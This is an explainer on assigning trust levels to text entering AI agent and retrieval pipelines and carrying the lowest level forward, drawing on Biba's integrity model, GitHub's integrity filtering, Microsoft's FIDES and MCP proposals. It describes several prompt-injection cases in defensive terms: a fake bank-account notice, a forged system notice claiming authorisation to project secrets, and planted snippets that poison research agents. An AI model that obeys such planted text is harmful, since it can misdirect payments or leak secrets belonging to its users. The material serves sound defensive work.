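# Carrying the lowest trust level through web, retrieval index and prompt pipelines

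## Why derived content takes the lowest trust level in its chain

A trust level is a rank that a software system gives a piece of text according to who could have influenced it and who checked it. AI assistants need these ranks because they work from sources that differ in trustworthiness. An assistant in a purchasing department may draw on its user's instructions, the firm's contracts, messages from suppliers and pages from the open web. It writes new text from these sources, such as summaries, notes, answers and orders, and each new piece needs a rank too. The usual solution in computer security is the minimum rule, which is nearly fifty years old and gives derived content the lowest trust level among everything that could have influenced it.

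### From a web page to an action

A language model by itself can use only its training and the text supplied with the question. Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search step that also provides documents. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) recounts that the technique's inventors wanted to ground the model's output in those documents and reduce unsupported claims.

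A crawler downloads a web page, and a converter reduces it to plain text. A splitter cuts the text into chunks, typically a few paragraphs each. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The index stores each embedding with its chunk. When a user asks a question, the system computes an embedding for the question and retrieves the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it. It puts those chunks, the question and the developer's standing instructions into one prompt, and the model writes its output.

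That output may be an answer or a request for a tool call, which is a call to an outside function such as "send e-mail" or "update supplier record". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that turns a model into an agent. The application runs each call the model requests, appends the result to the conversation and passes the whole conversation back to the model, until the model produces a final reply. Because the application, not the model, executes the call, ordinary code can first apply a gate, a check that looks up a label (the machine-readable record of a trust level, which the system keeps outside the text) and compares it with the level the action requires.

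The pipeline from web to index to prompt doesn't sort text by origin unless someone builds that in. Similarity search ranks text by subject, so a stranger's page about a supplier's bank details matches a question about those details as closely as the contract does. An operator could index only vetted documents, but *Curated retrieval versus open web search* points out that such a collection cannot cover every question. Web search covers nearly every question, but its results vary in quality. An assistant that needs both sources therefore gets vetted and unvetted text in the same prompt.

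### What a stranger's text can do

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in a model's input to make the model depart from its task. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, distinguish direct injection, where the attacker types into the prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants text in an e-mail, web page, file or tool result that the agent reads later. Indirect injection works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this channel as a single stream of tokens (the word fragments that models process) that mixes trusted and untrusted parts, and adds that persistent attackers have consistently bypassed delimiters meant to separate them.

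*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, and attackers have continued trying to break them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of such a contest up to August 2026, with scenarios that include unintended financial transactions.

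An attack can also succeed without any instruction. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a firm called Acme and keep the details, and on Tuesday asks it to pay. The invoice names an account that the attacker controls, so the agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still send the money to the attacker. A filter for suspicious commands would not flag an account number. This is a strong reason to rank text by its source instead of its appearance. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, locating unsafe behaviour in influence as well as content.

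Security engineers call this an integrity problem. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova write that integrity concerns which sources influenced a piece of data, and confidentiality concerns who may observe it. Data can need integrity protection without being confidential. Kenneth Biba, writing for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), gave the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many people may read it, but in a national emergency the logistics programs depend on nobody having tampered with it. Trust levels cover only integrity, so a system that holds secrets also needs a confidentiality label. That label can't replace the trust level, because, as Costa and colleagues note, a confidentiality check does not stop an injection and only limits where the data can go afterwards.

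### The purchasing assistant and the rule

Suppose the purchasing assistant uses five levels. The numbers are illustrative.

| Level | Origin of the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | unknown |
| 1 | open web |
| 2 | known partner |
| 3 | reviewed internal document |
| 4 | the user's instruction or recorded confirmation |

Answering a question requires level 1, while changing a supplier's bank account requires level 4. The firm has a reviewed contract (level 3) that states the supplier's account. The crawler has picked up a page from the supplier's website (level 1) that announces a new account. The page is at level 1 rather than 2 because nobody has confirmed the notice with the supplier, and anyone who broke into the site could have posted it. The user asks which account the firm should pay, and retrieval returns both documents.

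The minimum rule gives the trust level T of any derived item y:

T(y) = min { T(x) : x is an input to y }

The inputs to y are everything that could have influenced it, whether or not y quotes them. For the assistant's reply, they are the question (4), the contract (3) and the page (1), so the reply gets min(4, 3, 1) = 1. Level 1 is enough for an answer, so the user sees the reply. If the model then requests a change to the supplier's record, the gate blocks it because the request has level 1 and the change requires level 4.

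The reply stays at 1 even if it names the old account, straight from the contract, because the page could have shaped the reply in other ways. For instance, it could have led the model to describe the contract as out of date. Nobody can yet reliably trace which inputs a model's output depended on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise argues that for now one can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

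A trust level can be read as a guarantee, such as "nobody below level 3 could have influenced this text". If y has ten inputs, anyone who influenced one of them may have influenced y, so the guarantee holds for y only if it holds for all ten. The strongest guarantee we can give for y is therefore the weakest of the ten, which is why y takes the minimum trust level rather than some gentler combination. We don't have to estimate how persuasive the page was or how gullible the model is to reach this conclusion.

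The rule also takes little computation. Taking minima step by step gives the same number as taking one minimum over all the original sources, so a system can compute a new level from the labels of the immediate inputs without looking up the whole history. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the labels of an agent's run, and also proves that the level never rises and can fall only a finite number of times. With five levels, a run can drop at most four times. However, if one step loses the label, as a careless summary can, every later step computes its minimum from a wrong number.

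Programs count as inputs. Suppose the firm extracts the contract's text with a converter that somebody downloaded from the open web. The converter could have swapped digits in the account number, so the extracted text gets level 1 although the contract itself has level 3. With T(c) for the level of the code that did the work, the full rule is

T(y) = min { T(c), T(x) : x is an input to y }

A language model is also code, and the literature seems to disagree about whether to trust it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component, while Costa and colleagues assume a trusted model. If the formula included the model at level 0, every output would also be at level 0 and the labels would carry no information. The two positions are compatible if the model's level covers only tampering with the model itself and permission to act always comes from the gate. A planted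 backdoor would violate the assumption that the model is trusted, and the labels would not reveal it.

### Sets of tags, and orderings that run the other way

A single ranking of trust levels is often too crude. A legal review and a finance review check different things, and neither outranks the other. Biba's levels already allowed for this. Each level combined a class (confidential, secret or top secret) with a set of compartments, such as logistics or budget control. His "min" of two levels was their greatest lower bound, which consists of the lower class and only the compartments that both levels share.

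A summary of a contract tagged {legal, finance} and a price list tagged {finance} carries only the tag they share, {finance}. Combining a memo tagged {legal} with that price list yields the empty set, which is lower than either input. "The lowest level in the chain" therefore means the highest level that is at or below every input's level. Kravchenko and colleagues combine ranks and sets in one label, taking the minimum of the trust ranks and the intersection of the sets of permitted readers. For sets of possible writers, Costa and colleagues take the union. If Ann and Bob could have written one document and Bob and Carla another, all three could have influenced the summary. The union follows the same rule because a longer list of possible writers is a weaker guarantee.

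Some papers also order their labels in reverse. Costa and colleagues place "trusted" below "untrusted", so combining two labels means taking the higher one, which they call the join. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) follows the same convention and lets a tool call pass when its labels are at most the level in the policy. This is equivalent to the minimum rule, but copying the code into a system where higher numbers mean more trust is dangerous. In the purchasing assistant, an "at most" test would pass because 1 is at most 4, and the web page could change the bank account.

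### Biba's low-water mark

Biba's report deals with programs and files. Every program and every file has an integrity level, and under his low-water-mark policy a program may read anything, but reading can cost it rank. After program s reads file o,

new level of s = min { old level of s, level of o }

and from then on s may modify only files at or below its new level. For a language model the translation is direct. The model's run takes the place of the program, pages and notes take the place of files, and the falling level becomes the context label, the minimum over everything the model has read so far in the run.

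Biba proved that under this policy information cannot move to a higher trust level. Suppose a claim passes through a chain of files, with a program at each step that reads one file and writes to the next. After reading a file, each program has a trust level no higher than that file's, and it may write only to files at or below its own level. The last file's level is therefore no higher than the first's. In the purchasing case, if the system enforces the rule at every write, the account number from the web page can never reach a level-4 record, however many chunks, notes and summaries it passes through.

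The report describes two other policies that have modern counterparts. Strict integrity forbids a program to read anything below its own level. This is close to setting a floor, the lowest trust level a task admits, and removing everything below it before it reaches the model. The ring policy keeps levels fixed, lets programs read data at any level, and makes each program responsible for checking what it reads. An ordinary AI assistant without trust labels is in much the same position, except that MITRE wanted somebody to verify the program, and nobody knows how to verify a language model in that sense.

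Biba acknowledged the low-water mark's "rather disagreeable behavior". A program can lose access to files it needs by reading lower-trust data, and only a restart restores that access. The wider tendency of labels to become more restrictive over time is now called label creep.

Zhou and colleagues have tested the policy on recent models. Their system lowers a model's privileges to those of whatever source it has just read. They used the Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office work with planted injections. All four models resisted all 105 attacks without the policy, so the researchers simulated the worst case by giving the model any planted instruction as its own task. Between 16 and 42 per cent of injections then succeeded without the policy, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it in 735 runs per model. That zero was close to guaranteed, since the policy blocks the action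 whatever the model does. The drop in task completion is more informative. Under attack, the models completed 67 to 76 per cent of tasks without the policy and 40 to 48 per cent with it. Girrens and Wang, whose checks also cover confidentiality, saw completion on AgentDojo fall from 53 to 29 per cent, mostly because legitimate tasks also need to pass outside data into protected actions.

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described in 1982, is a stricter standard. Applied to integrity, it requires that high-trust results stay the same however the low-trust inputs change. Rewriting or deleting the supplier's page, for example, would never change the payment record. Few agents fully meet this standard, because low-trust text usually affects something, even if only whether the assistant asks the user a question. Costa and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that covers direct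 flows of data but not what an observer might infer from the order of tool calls. Kravchenko and colleagues also say their system doesn't provide general noninterference, since it permits authorised and logged exceptions.

### Averages and decay

The minimum rule is strict, but averaging the sources' trust levels instead can hide the least trusted source. Suppose a summary draws on nine reviewed documents at level 3 and one web page at level 1. The average is (9 × 3 + 1) / 10 = 2.8, which rounds to 3, the same level the summary would get without the web page. With 99 reviewed documents the average rises to 2.98, yet the web page can still contain an injection or a false account number.

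Averaging also treats ranks as quantities, when they only give an order. The five levels could just as well be numbered 0, 1, 10, 11 and 12, since the order is the same. The ten sources would then average exactly 10, the number for a known partner, whereas under the original numbering they average close to "reviewed". The minimum is the web page's level under both numberings.

Real systems use weighted averages, though not always across sources. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) scores each retrieved document as 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency with other documents + 0.20 × relevance, and drops anything below 0.35. Provenance, the record of where a text came from and what happened to it on the way, gets the largest weight, and relevance gets the smallest because attackers optimise for it. This weighting is sensible, but it can still let through a document from a source tagged as poisoned. Such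 a document has a provenance score of 0.1, which contributes 0.045, and full marks on the other two criteria add 0.55, so it passes with 0.595. An average is better suited to estimating how likely a claim is to be true, where ten independent sources that agree count for more than one.

The other candidate is decay, which discounts trust by, say, 10 per cent at every processing step, on the theory that a copy of a copy deserves less confidence. A contract that starts at 1.0 and goes through seven clean steps (download, conversion, chunking, indexing, retrieval, summary, cache) ends at 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A web page that starts at 0.6 and reaches the model in one step ends at 0.54 and outranks the contract, even though no untrusted party had access to the contract. If an engineer then splits the conversion into three small programs, the contract drops to 0.39, although the same people could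 have influenced it. Decay lowers trust according to the number of steps, but the concern was who could have influenced the content. Under the minimum rule, seven clean steps leave the contract at 3.

A model can garble a figure each time it rewrites content. This risk concerns accuracy rather than trust, so a system can count the rewritings in the provenance record without changing the trust level.

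### Trust levels and truth

A high trust level does not make a statement true, and the reviewed contract, for example, may be out of date. Biba noted of integrity in general that a person of integrity behaves consistently with some standard, which implies nothing about the quality of the standard. *GenProve* (2026), which covers models that record the provenance of each sentence they write, warns that correct provenance does not guarantee an accurate statement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that authentication establishes origin but not safety or correctness.

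A low trust level does not make a statement false. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) observes that a source with an interest in the matter is not necessarily wrong or malicious. Suppliers do change banks, so the page may be correct and the contract out of date. In that case the firm ought to make the change, but the gate blocked it because a level 1 announcement could have come from anyone.

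## Assigning a trust level where content enters

The minimum rule passes trust levels on but doesn't set the first one, and a mistake in that first level carries through to everything derived from the text. The first level therefore has to be based on facts that the text's author can't change by rewording it, mainly how the text arrived and which account sent it.

### From entry channels to labels

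An operator begins by listing every channel through which text can reach the model. These include web search, e-mail, file uploads and tool descriptions, which are easy to forget. Many assistants reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for messages between an AI application and the servers that offer tools. Metere (2026) points out in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that MCP standardises the messages but not trust, since the application reads whatever list of tools a server declares. Applications usually put that list into the prompt, so whoever runs the server can write to the model before any tool has run.

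Content can also reach an agent through the scripts that prepare its run. GitHub filters what these scripts fetch for the AI agents that software projects run on its platform. The filter applies the project's minimum trust level but not its list of blocked accounts, so a blocked person's text could still reach the agent through a script's output.

The operator then works out who could write to each channel, which is often a larger group than the people who normally do. A contract archive gets level 3 only if nobody can save a file there without review. If everyone who can write to a channel is equally trusted, the channel alone determines the trust level. A mailbox receives messages from partners and strangers, so the level of each message also depends on its sender. The sender chooses the name in the "From" line, so code should check the sender's authentication instead of relying on that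 name.

For the purchasing assistant, this could produce the following list.

| Entry channel | Who could have written the text | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Message that the logged-in user types | the user | 4 |
| Confirmation that the user gives in a separate dialog | the user | 4 |
| Contract archive that accepts only reviewed files | staff, subject to review | 3 |
| Supplier portal behind a login | the supplier | 2 |
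| Employees' shared notes | any employee | 2 |
| Text that the user pastes or uploads | anyone | 1 |
| Supplier's public website and search results | anyone able to publish there or break in | 1 |
| Old files with no record of origin | unknown | 0 |

Pasted text gets level 1 because the user chose it but may not have written it. The interface has to keep pasted text separate from typed instructions, since code can't reliably separate them afterwards. Employees' notes don't fit any of the five levels. They lack the review that level 3 requires, so the firm rounds them down to level 2. The developer's standing instructions need level 4 because they enter every prompt, and a lower level would cap the trust level of every run.

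Finally, code stores the trust level in a record beside the text, along with the source, the time of arrival, the authenticated author and the rule that produced the level. If the firm later discovers that anyone could upload to the contract archive, it can use the recorded rule to find every item that needs a new level.

### GitHub's levels, guards and floor

GitHub's "integrity filtering" is a detailed working example of this procedure. Anyone can post a bug report (an "issue") on a public project, and outsiders can propose code changes ("pull requests"), which the project's maintainers may merge into the main version. An agent that reads this material routinely reads text written by strangers. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that an item's trust level depends on both its author and the vetting it has passed.

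| Level | What qualifies | Tasks that suit this floor |
|---|---|---|
| merged | merged pull requests and commits in the main version, whoever wrote them | code review and refactoring |
| approved | content from owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories; recognised bots | documentation |
| unapproved | content from contributors, including first-time contributors | sorting and labelling issues (triage) |
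| none | content from accounts with no history in the project | spam detection, with human review of the output |
| blocked | content from accounts the project has blocked | none, since the filter always removes it |

Vetting can matter more than authorship here. Once a maintainer merges a stranger's code change, that change has a higher trust level than a maintainer's comment. Maintainers can also raise or lower the level of individual items by hand.

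A guard is software that contains the rules for one data source. GitHub's guard inspects a tool call's arguments and the response's metadata, such as the author's relationship to the project, and returns a set of tags for each item. A second program, the reference monitor, then compares those tags with the agent's minimum and passes an item if it has every tag in the minimum. In a simplified case, an approved item is tagged both "unapproved" and "approved", while a contributor's comment is tagged only "unapproved". If the minimum includes both tags, the monitor passes the approved item and removes the comment.

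The monitor treats tags as opaque strings. It has no information about what a collaborator is or that "approved:myorg/web-app" refers to a GitHub project. To add Jira, a separate issue tracker, engineers would write a new guard and leave the monitor unchanged. The monitor, which enforces the policy, therefore stays small enough to check thoroughly, but a mistake in a guard still produces a wrong label that the monitor will enforce. Tags that name a project also limit trust to that project, since a maintainer of one project may be unknown in another.

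The floor is one line in the workflow's configuration. GitHub's gateway, which handles the agent's tool calls, removes items below the floor before they reach the model and logs the tool, the author and the reason. GitHub Next suggests starting at "approved", reading the log and adjusting the floor if the agent needs more or less content. The log matters because the agent receives a shorter list with no sign that anything is missing. An agent asked whether anyone has reported a bug could answer no because the filter removed the only report.

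With the recommended floor for code review, "merged", an agent can't use the filtered tools to read open pull requests, although reviewing those is what most people mean by code review. GitHub's reference documentation also allows "approved" for this purpose, but that floor still excludes an outsider's proposal until somebody vouches for it. The "merged" floor suits an agent that checks or rewrites code the project has already accepted.

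GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and posts malicious comments, the system still labels them "approved". The filter also doesn't stop leaks between repositories, because it doesn't yet enforce confidentiality labels. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes the defences around the filter, which include a firewall and a stage that holds the agent's proposed changes until other software has checked them. A project can also, for instance, limit an agent to three new pull requests per run, which reduces the damage from a wrong label but doesn't correct it.

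A maintainer can also accidentally raise the trust level of a stranger's text. If she pastes a customer's e-mail into a comment, the guard labels the comment "approved" because it comes from her account. A support form that files customers' messages as issues in a private repository would have the same effect on a larger scale, since everything in private repositories counts as approved. To avoid this, an operator would have to treat the form as a separate channel that strangers can write to.

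### How many levels to use

FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues, uses two integrity levels, "trusted" and "untrusted". Microsoft ships a version of it as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. System prompts, internal databases and signed configuration files count as trusted. E-mails, issue texts, scraped pages and responses from third-party services count as untrusted. A developer only has to decide whether each source is trusted and whether each sensitive tool may run after the model has read untrusted text.

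A two-level trust scheme can't record both who wrote a file and who accepted it. Suppose an outsider writes a file for a public project and a maintainer merges it into the main version. Microsoft and GitHub have added two-level labels to GitHub's own MCP server, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* reports that these mark all files and issues from public repositories as untrusted. Integrity filtering puts the same file at its highest level. Both labels are defensible, since a stranger wrote the file and a maintainer accepted it.

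Before the five-level scheme, GitHub (2025) offered a "lockdown mode" that admitted only content from collaborators with permission to change the code. That mode would be little use to a triage agent, which mainly reads reports from everyone else. The "unapproved" level lets such an agent read reports from regular outsiders without admitting every new account. "Merged" lets a refactoring agent ignore the discussion around the code, and "blocked" keeps out a known spammer even when a project sets the lowest possible minimum trust level.

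An extra trust level is worth having if at least one task or action has a different rule for it than for the levels next to it. The purchasing assistant so far has thresholds only at 1 (for answers) and 4 (for bank details), so levels 1, 2 and 3 all permit the same things. Levels 2 and 3 would become useful if, for example, the firm decided that a partner's message may update a delivery date but only a reviewed document may change an agreed price.

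Each level also adds a boundary that somebody has to define and attackers can try to cross. GitHub's guard has to check who wrote an item, whether a maintainer merged it and whether the repository is private. Some of its boundaries are much stronger than others. Moving from "unapproved" to "approved" normally takes a maintainer's decision, but "unapproved" already includes first-time contributors, so requiring that level will deter throwaway accounts more than a patient attacker.

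The operator must also decide whether to label whole tools or single items. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, labels tools, because labelling every piece of data is hard at scale and public directories already list more than 16,000 MCP servers. His labels concern confidentiality and have two values, but trust levels raise the same problem. A single file-reading tool may open both public and private repositories, so no fixed label is right for it. Ntousakis suggests having the tool return a label with each response, or having developers split it into two tools. The model would then choose between the two tools, so each would have to refuse files of the wrong kind. Even labelling tools takes manual work, which he names as his system's main limitation.

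Labelling individual items helps only if code acts on the labels before the model reads the items. For example, a mailbox search might return nine messages from partners and one from a stranger. If the model reads all ten, its context label falls to the stranger's level, whatever the labels on the other nine. If the application uses the labels to drop or hide the stranger's message first, the context label can stay at 2.

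### Keeping labels out of the text and away from the model

Microsoft's documentation for FIDES describes an attack that shows why software shouldn't read trust levels from the text itself, where an attacker could write "trusted". The attacker files an issue that looks like a normal report of a failed build but ends with a fake system notice, which claims that the user is a maintainer who has already authorised access to the project's secrets. FIDES labels the entire issue untrusted, including the fake notice, because it came from a channel open to the public.

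The trust label must be stored in a field that the text's author can't write to. FIDES stores it in the metadata of each content item. For MCP tools, Microsoft puts labels in the message's "_meta" field, separate from the content. A developer may also print the label next to a passage in the prompt, in case this helps the model, but the gate should read only the stored label.

The model shouldn't set the label either, because it would have to read the attacker's text to rate it. A page that looks official might then get a higher level than a plainly written contract. Microsoft's design avoids this by basing enforcement on labels that don't depend on the model's judgement. The system can still let a model or spam classifier lower a label. If an attacker fools it, the text keeps the level its channel gave it. A false alarm does more harm, because it can remove a genuine document from a task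 that needed it.

A browser tool that the firm's engineers wrote and reviewed may deserve level 3 as software, but a page it fetches from the open web gets min(3, 1) = 1. Level 3 means the tool probably copied the page correctly, but the page's author is still a stranger. The minimum has to include the level of the page itself as well as the levels of the call's arguments. If the user types the page's address, the address has level 4, and software that used only the arguments' levels would give the stranger's page level 4 too.

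FIDES lets developers prevent this by declaring a fetching tool's output untrusted, which overrides the labels of its inputs. They should always make this declaration, because the documentation is inconsistent about what happens without it. According to one passage, the output of an undeclared tool gets the combined label of its inputs, which suits a tool that summarises text already in the system. According to another, the output gets a default label, normally "untrusted". A web page fetched from an address the user typed would therefore be trusted under the first rule but normally untrusted under the second.

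### When a label is missing

Someone will eventually connect a tool and forget to label it. A system that treats unlabelled content as trusted (fails open) keeps running, but it lets through any attack that arrives through that tool. Treating the content as untrusted (failing closed) blocks the attack along with legitimate work. In FIDES, one unlabelled result can make the rest of a run untrusted, after which the system refuses to call protected tools or asks the user for approval. Microsoft notes that frequent approval requests make people less vigilant.

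Failing closed is still the better default at the point of entry, partly because people notice it. When a missing label blocks a purchase, someone complains and the label gets added, but nobody notices text wrongly labelled "trusted" until an attacker exploits it. In the purchasing assistant, unlabelled text gets level 0, which is too low even for use in answers, so if someone forgets to label a tool's output, users notice the first time they need that tool.

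Existing systems mix the two defaults. Microsoft treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted, but treats a content item without a label as trusted, on the assumption that a developer wrote it. That assumption fails if the developer's code inserts a downloaded page into the conversation without going through a tool. GitHub automatically applies the "approved" floor to public repositories and no floor to private ones. Its decision to count everything in a private repository as approved matters more than the missing floor, which that content would pass anyway.

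Teams that add labels to a running system can reduce disruption with a trial period. FIDES has a mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, so developers can see which actions it would have refused and fix the missing labels before they turn on blocking. FIDES doesn't protect the agent during the trial, so a team should keep the trial short or restrict the agent's tools until it ends.

### Labels from outside tools

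An operator can't inspect every document behind an outside server, so it would help if the server labelled its own results. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog, the March 2025 specification introduced four yes-or-no hints that describe tools. The closest to a trust level is "openWorldHint", which signals that a tool deals with outside entities and may therefore return untrusted text. Under the specification, a tool without hints counts as open-world and potentially destructive, although applications differ in how strictly they follow this. The hints describe a tool in general, so they can't distinguish one search result from another.

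SEP-1913, a proposed extension written by people at GitHub and OpenAI, would label the data as well. Sam Morrow of GitHub summarised it in November 2025 in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, a related proposal. A server could mark a result as sensitive, private, open-world or a sign of malicious activity, and name the result's sources. In a mixed result, such as a list of search hits, each item could have its own marks. Requests would then carry the marks to the next tool.

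Under the proposal's propagation rules, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall. A yes-or-no mark stays on once any item sets it, and the list of sources only grows. For the open-world mark, this is the minimum rule with two trust levels, because one outside item marks everything that follows.

SEP-1913 was a draft in March 2026 and seems to have made little progress since. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April, still lists it as a draft and treats labels on tool responses as an open question. The charter belongs to a discussion group that can recommend changes but can't adopt them. The protocol's official index of accepted and final proposals, with entries dated as late as October 2026, doesn't include SEP-1913. Microsoft already sends labels in the "_meta" field and plans to seek agreement on a proposal of its own. Applications that don't recognise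 its labels will ignore them, so for now the labels help only where both the sender and the receiving application support them.

Even with a common format, applications would still have to decide whether to believe a label. When MCP's developers reviewed the original hints, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how an application could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that applications should ignore all such hints from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification allows the hints but requires applications to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. The same objection applies to SEP-1913, because a malicious server could label an attacker's text as harmless.

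However, the objection applies only to claims that raise trust. If a server marks its own output as open-world, the application can believe it, since a false claim of that kind costs some usefulness but gives the text no extra power. The operator can therefore set a ceiling for each server and calculate

level of a result = min { ceiling for the server, level the server claims }

The operator sets the ceiling based on their knowledge of who runs the server. Metere's proposal would support this step by requiring attestation, a verifiable statement about a server, before an application admits the server. But attestation can't verify everything a genuine server relays, such as a stranger's comment.

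Suppose a supplier connects its own MCP server to the purchasing assistant, and the firm sets the server's ceiling at 2. If the server labels a bank notice as level 4, the assistant records min(2, 4) = 2. If the server marks a customer review as open-web text, the assistant records min(2, 1) = 1. An unmarked result also gets 1, because the firm knows this server relays public reviews and can't tell whether the result is one.

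## Keeping trust levels through chunking, indexing and retrieval

A document gets its trust level when it arrives, but the model reads only chunks of it. The splitter therefore has to copy the level onto every chunk, and the index has to return it with every search result. The level is easy to lose at this stage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that vector databases, which store and search embeddings, often optimise for similarity and carry little information about trust.

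### The record each chunk needs

For a clause in one of the purchasing firm's contracts, the record could look like this.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | contract archive, file 118, clause 4 | finding every chunk from a source, for instance when the source's level changes |
| Fetch time | 3 March 2026, 09:14 | knowing which version of the source the system read |
| Content hash | 9f2c… | detecting later changes to the chunk's text |
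| Level | 3 | filtering, and computing the level of anything derived from the chunk |
| Assigned by | rule "reviewed archive", version 2 | finding every level that a faulty rule or a careless person produced |

A content hash is a short string that a program computes from a text, and it changes if even one digit of the text changes. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists hashes and digital signatures among the ways to check a document's integrity. A matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed since the hash was computed, so a false notice that the crawler fetched in March will still match in October. Identical texts from two sources also have the same hash, so the hash can't replace the source identifier.

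Any program that can write to the index could write a false level, so the indexing service should look up the source's level itself and ignore any level the calling program supplies.

### Embeddings, titles and synthetic questions

Many pipelines also store text that a language model writes about each chunk, such as a title or a few synthetic questions that the chunk answers. The questions help because a user's question often resembles another question more than a contract clause. These texts and their embeddings are derived content, so the minimum rule applies to them. A level-3 clause gives a level-3 title if the model read nothing below level 3 while writing it.

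That condition fails if one model call writes titles for twenty chunks at once and one of them is a web page at level 1. The page could contain an instruction to title the contract "superseded", so all twenty titles get level 1. The operator can avoid this by making one call per chunk or by batching only chunks of the same level. A similar problem arises when a pipeline puts a summary of the whole document at the top of each chunk. If strangers wrote part of the document, their text may have influenced the summary, which is now in every chunk.

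A chunk's embedding can also depend on text outside the chunk. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to compute embeddings. In early chunking, the embedding model processes each chunk separately. In late chunking, it processes the whole document first and then divides the result into chunks, so each chunk's embedding reflects the entire document. A stranger's comment at the bottom of a page may then change which questions retrieve a chunk at the top, even though it can't change that chunk's words. In that case, the system should store a lower trust level for the embedding than for the text, or embed each author's text separately.

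### Pages with several authors

Suppose the supplier's portal carries a delivery notice, and any customer can comment below it. The supplier wrote the notice (level 2), while the comments could come from anyone (level 1). To keep both levels, the system has to find where the notice ends and the comments begin.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives a usable test, developed for agents that operate web pages. A region of a page is user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. The time shown on a comment is user-generated because the commenter chooses when to post, but the word "created" that the site prints before it is not.

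Applying this test by hand to every page would be tedious, so *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) has a language model examine a site's HTML structure, such as its tags and class names, and propose which elements hold user-generated text. The researchers tell the model to choose the smallest elements that display such text, because larger containers also hold the site's own text. They then ask it to look for regions it missed.

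Missing a comment, which gives a stranger's text level 2, is a more serious mistake than marking too much as user-generated, which drops part of the notice to level 1. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* therefore hides everything by default and shows the agent's main model only the regions that match a rule for trusted content. An indexer can do the same by giving level 1 to any region that matches no such rule. It has to do this before it converts the page to plain text, because the conversion discards the structure that marks the boundaries between regions.

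Splitting by author also has to come before chunking. Suppose the page has an 835-word notice followed by 665 words of comments, and the splitter makes 250-word chunks. If it separates the authors first, the notice yields four chunks at level 2 and the comments yield three at level 1. If it cuts the page as a whole, the fourth chunk (words 751 to 1,000) contains 85 words of the notice and 165 words of comments, so the minimum rule puts the whole chunk at level 1. A task with a floor of 2 then can't use the last 85 words of the notice, which might include the supplier's delivery date.

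Overlap makes this worse. Splitters often repeat the end of one chunk at the start of the next, so that a sentence on the boundary survives whole in at least one chunk. With an overlap of 50 words, a new chunk starts every 200 words, and two chunks now cross the boundary between the authors:

| Words | From the notice | From comments | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401–650 | 250 | 0 | 2 |
| 601–850 | 235 | 15 | 1 |
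| 801–1,050 | 35 | 215 | 1 |

With overlap, the last 185 words of the notice don't appear in any level-2 chunk, compared with 85 words without overlap. Labeling each chunk by its main author would give level 2 to 15 words from a stranger in the chunk covering words 601 to 850, though it would keep most of the notice in level-2 chunks.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open-source agents that search the web and write reports. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the snippet of a single page, typically a Reddit thread. When an agent received the altered snippet, 38 to 51 per cent of its reports mentioned the invented item. In a second test, they added about 130 words to the end of full threads. The added text made up only 0.5 to 4 per cent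 of the retrieved text, but 30 to 53 per cent of the reports mentioned the invented item. None of the three agents filtered content within a page, so they took in the planted text with the rest of the thread.

The safe procedure is to split the text by author, label each part, and then cut chunks that overlap only within one author's text. Later steps can still mix trust levels. Some systems search small chunks but then give the model the neighbouring chunks or the whole page for context, and this longer passage needs a new label, set to the lowest trust level of anything in it. The indexer can add context to a comment without changing the comment's label, because it is already at level 1. For example, a comment that reads "this is wrong since March" makes little sense without the notice's title, so the indexer can include the title in the chunk.

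### Filtering before or after ranking

When a task requires a minimum trust level, the system can apply it before, during or after the search. *VADER* (2026) distinguishes pre-filtering, which removes items that don't qualify before searching, from post-filtering, which searches everything and then discards results that don't qualify. Inline filtering checks each item during the search. A system that tracks trust levels can also admit everything and rely on the labels.

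Suppose the user asks the purchasing assistant what payment terms the firm agreed with a supplier, and the task has a floor of 3. The index holds three relevant contract passages at level 3, with similarity scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75. It also holds ten web passages at level 1 that all score above 0.80. The system retrieves ten passages.

| Method | Passages that the model receives | Context label |
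|---|---|---|
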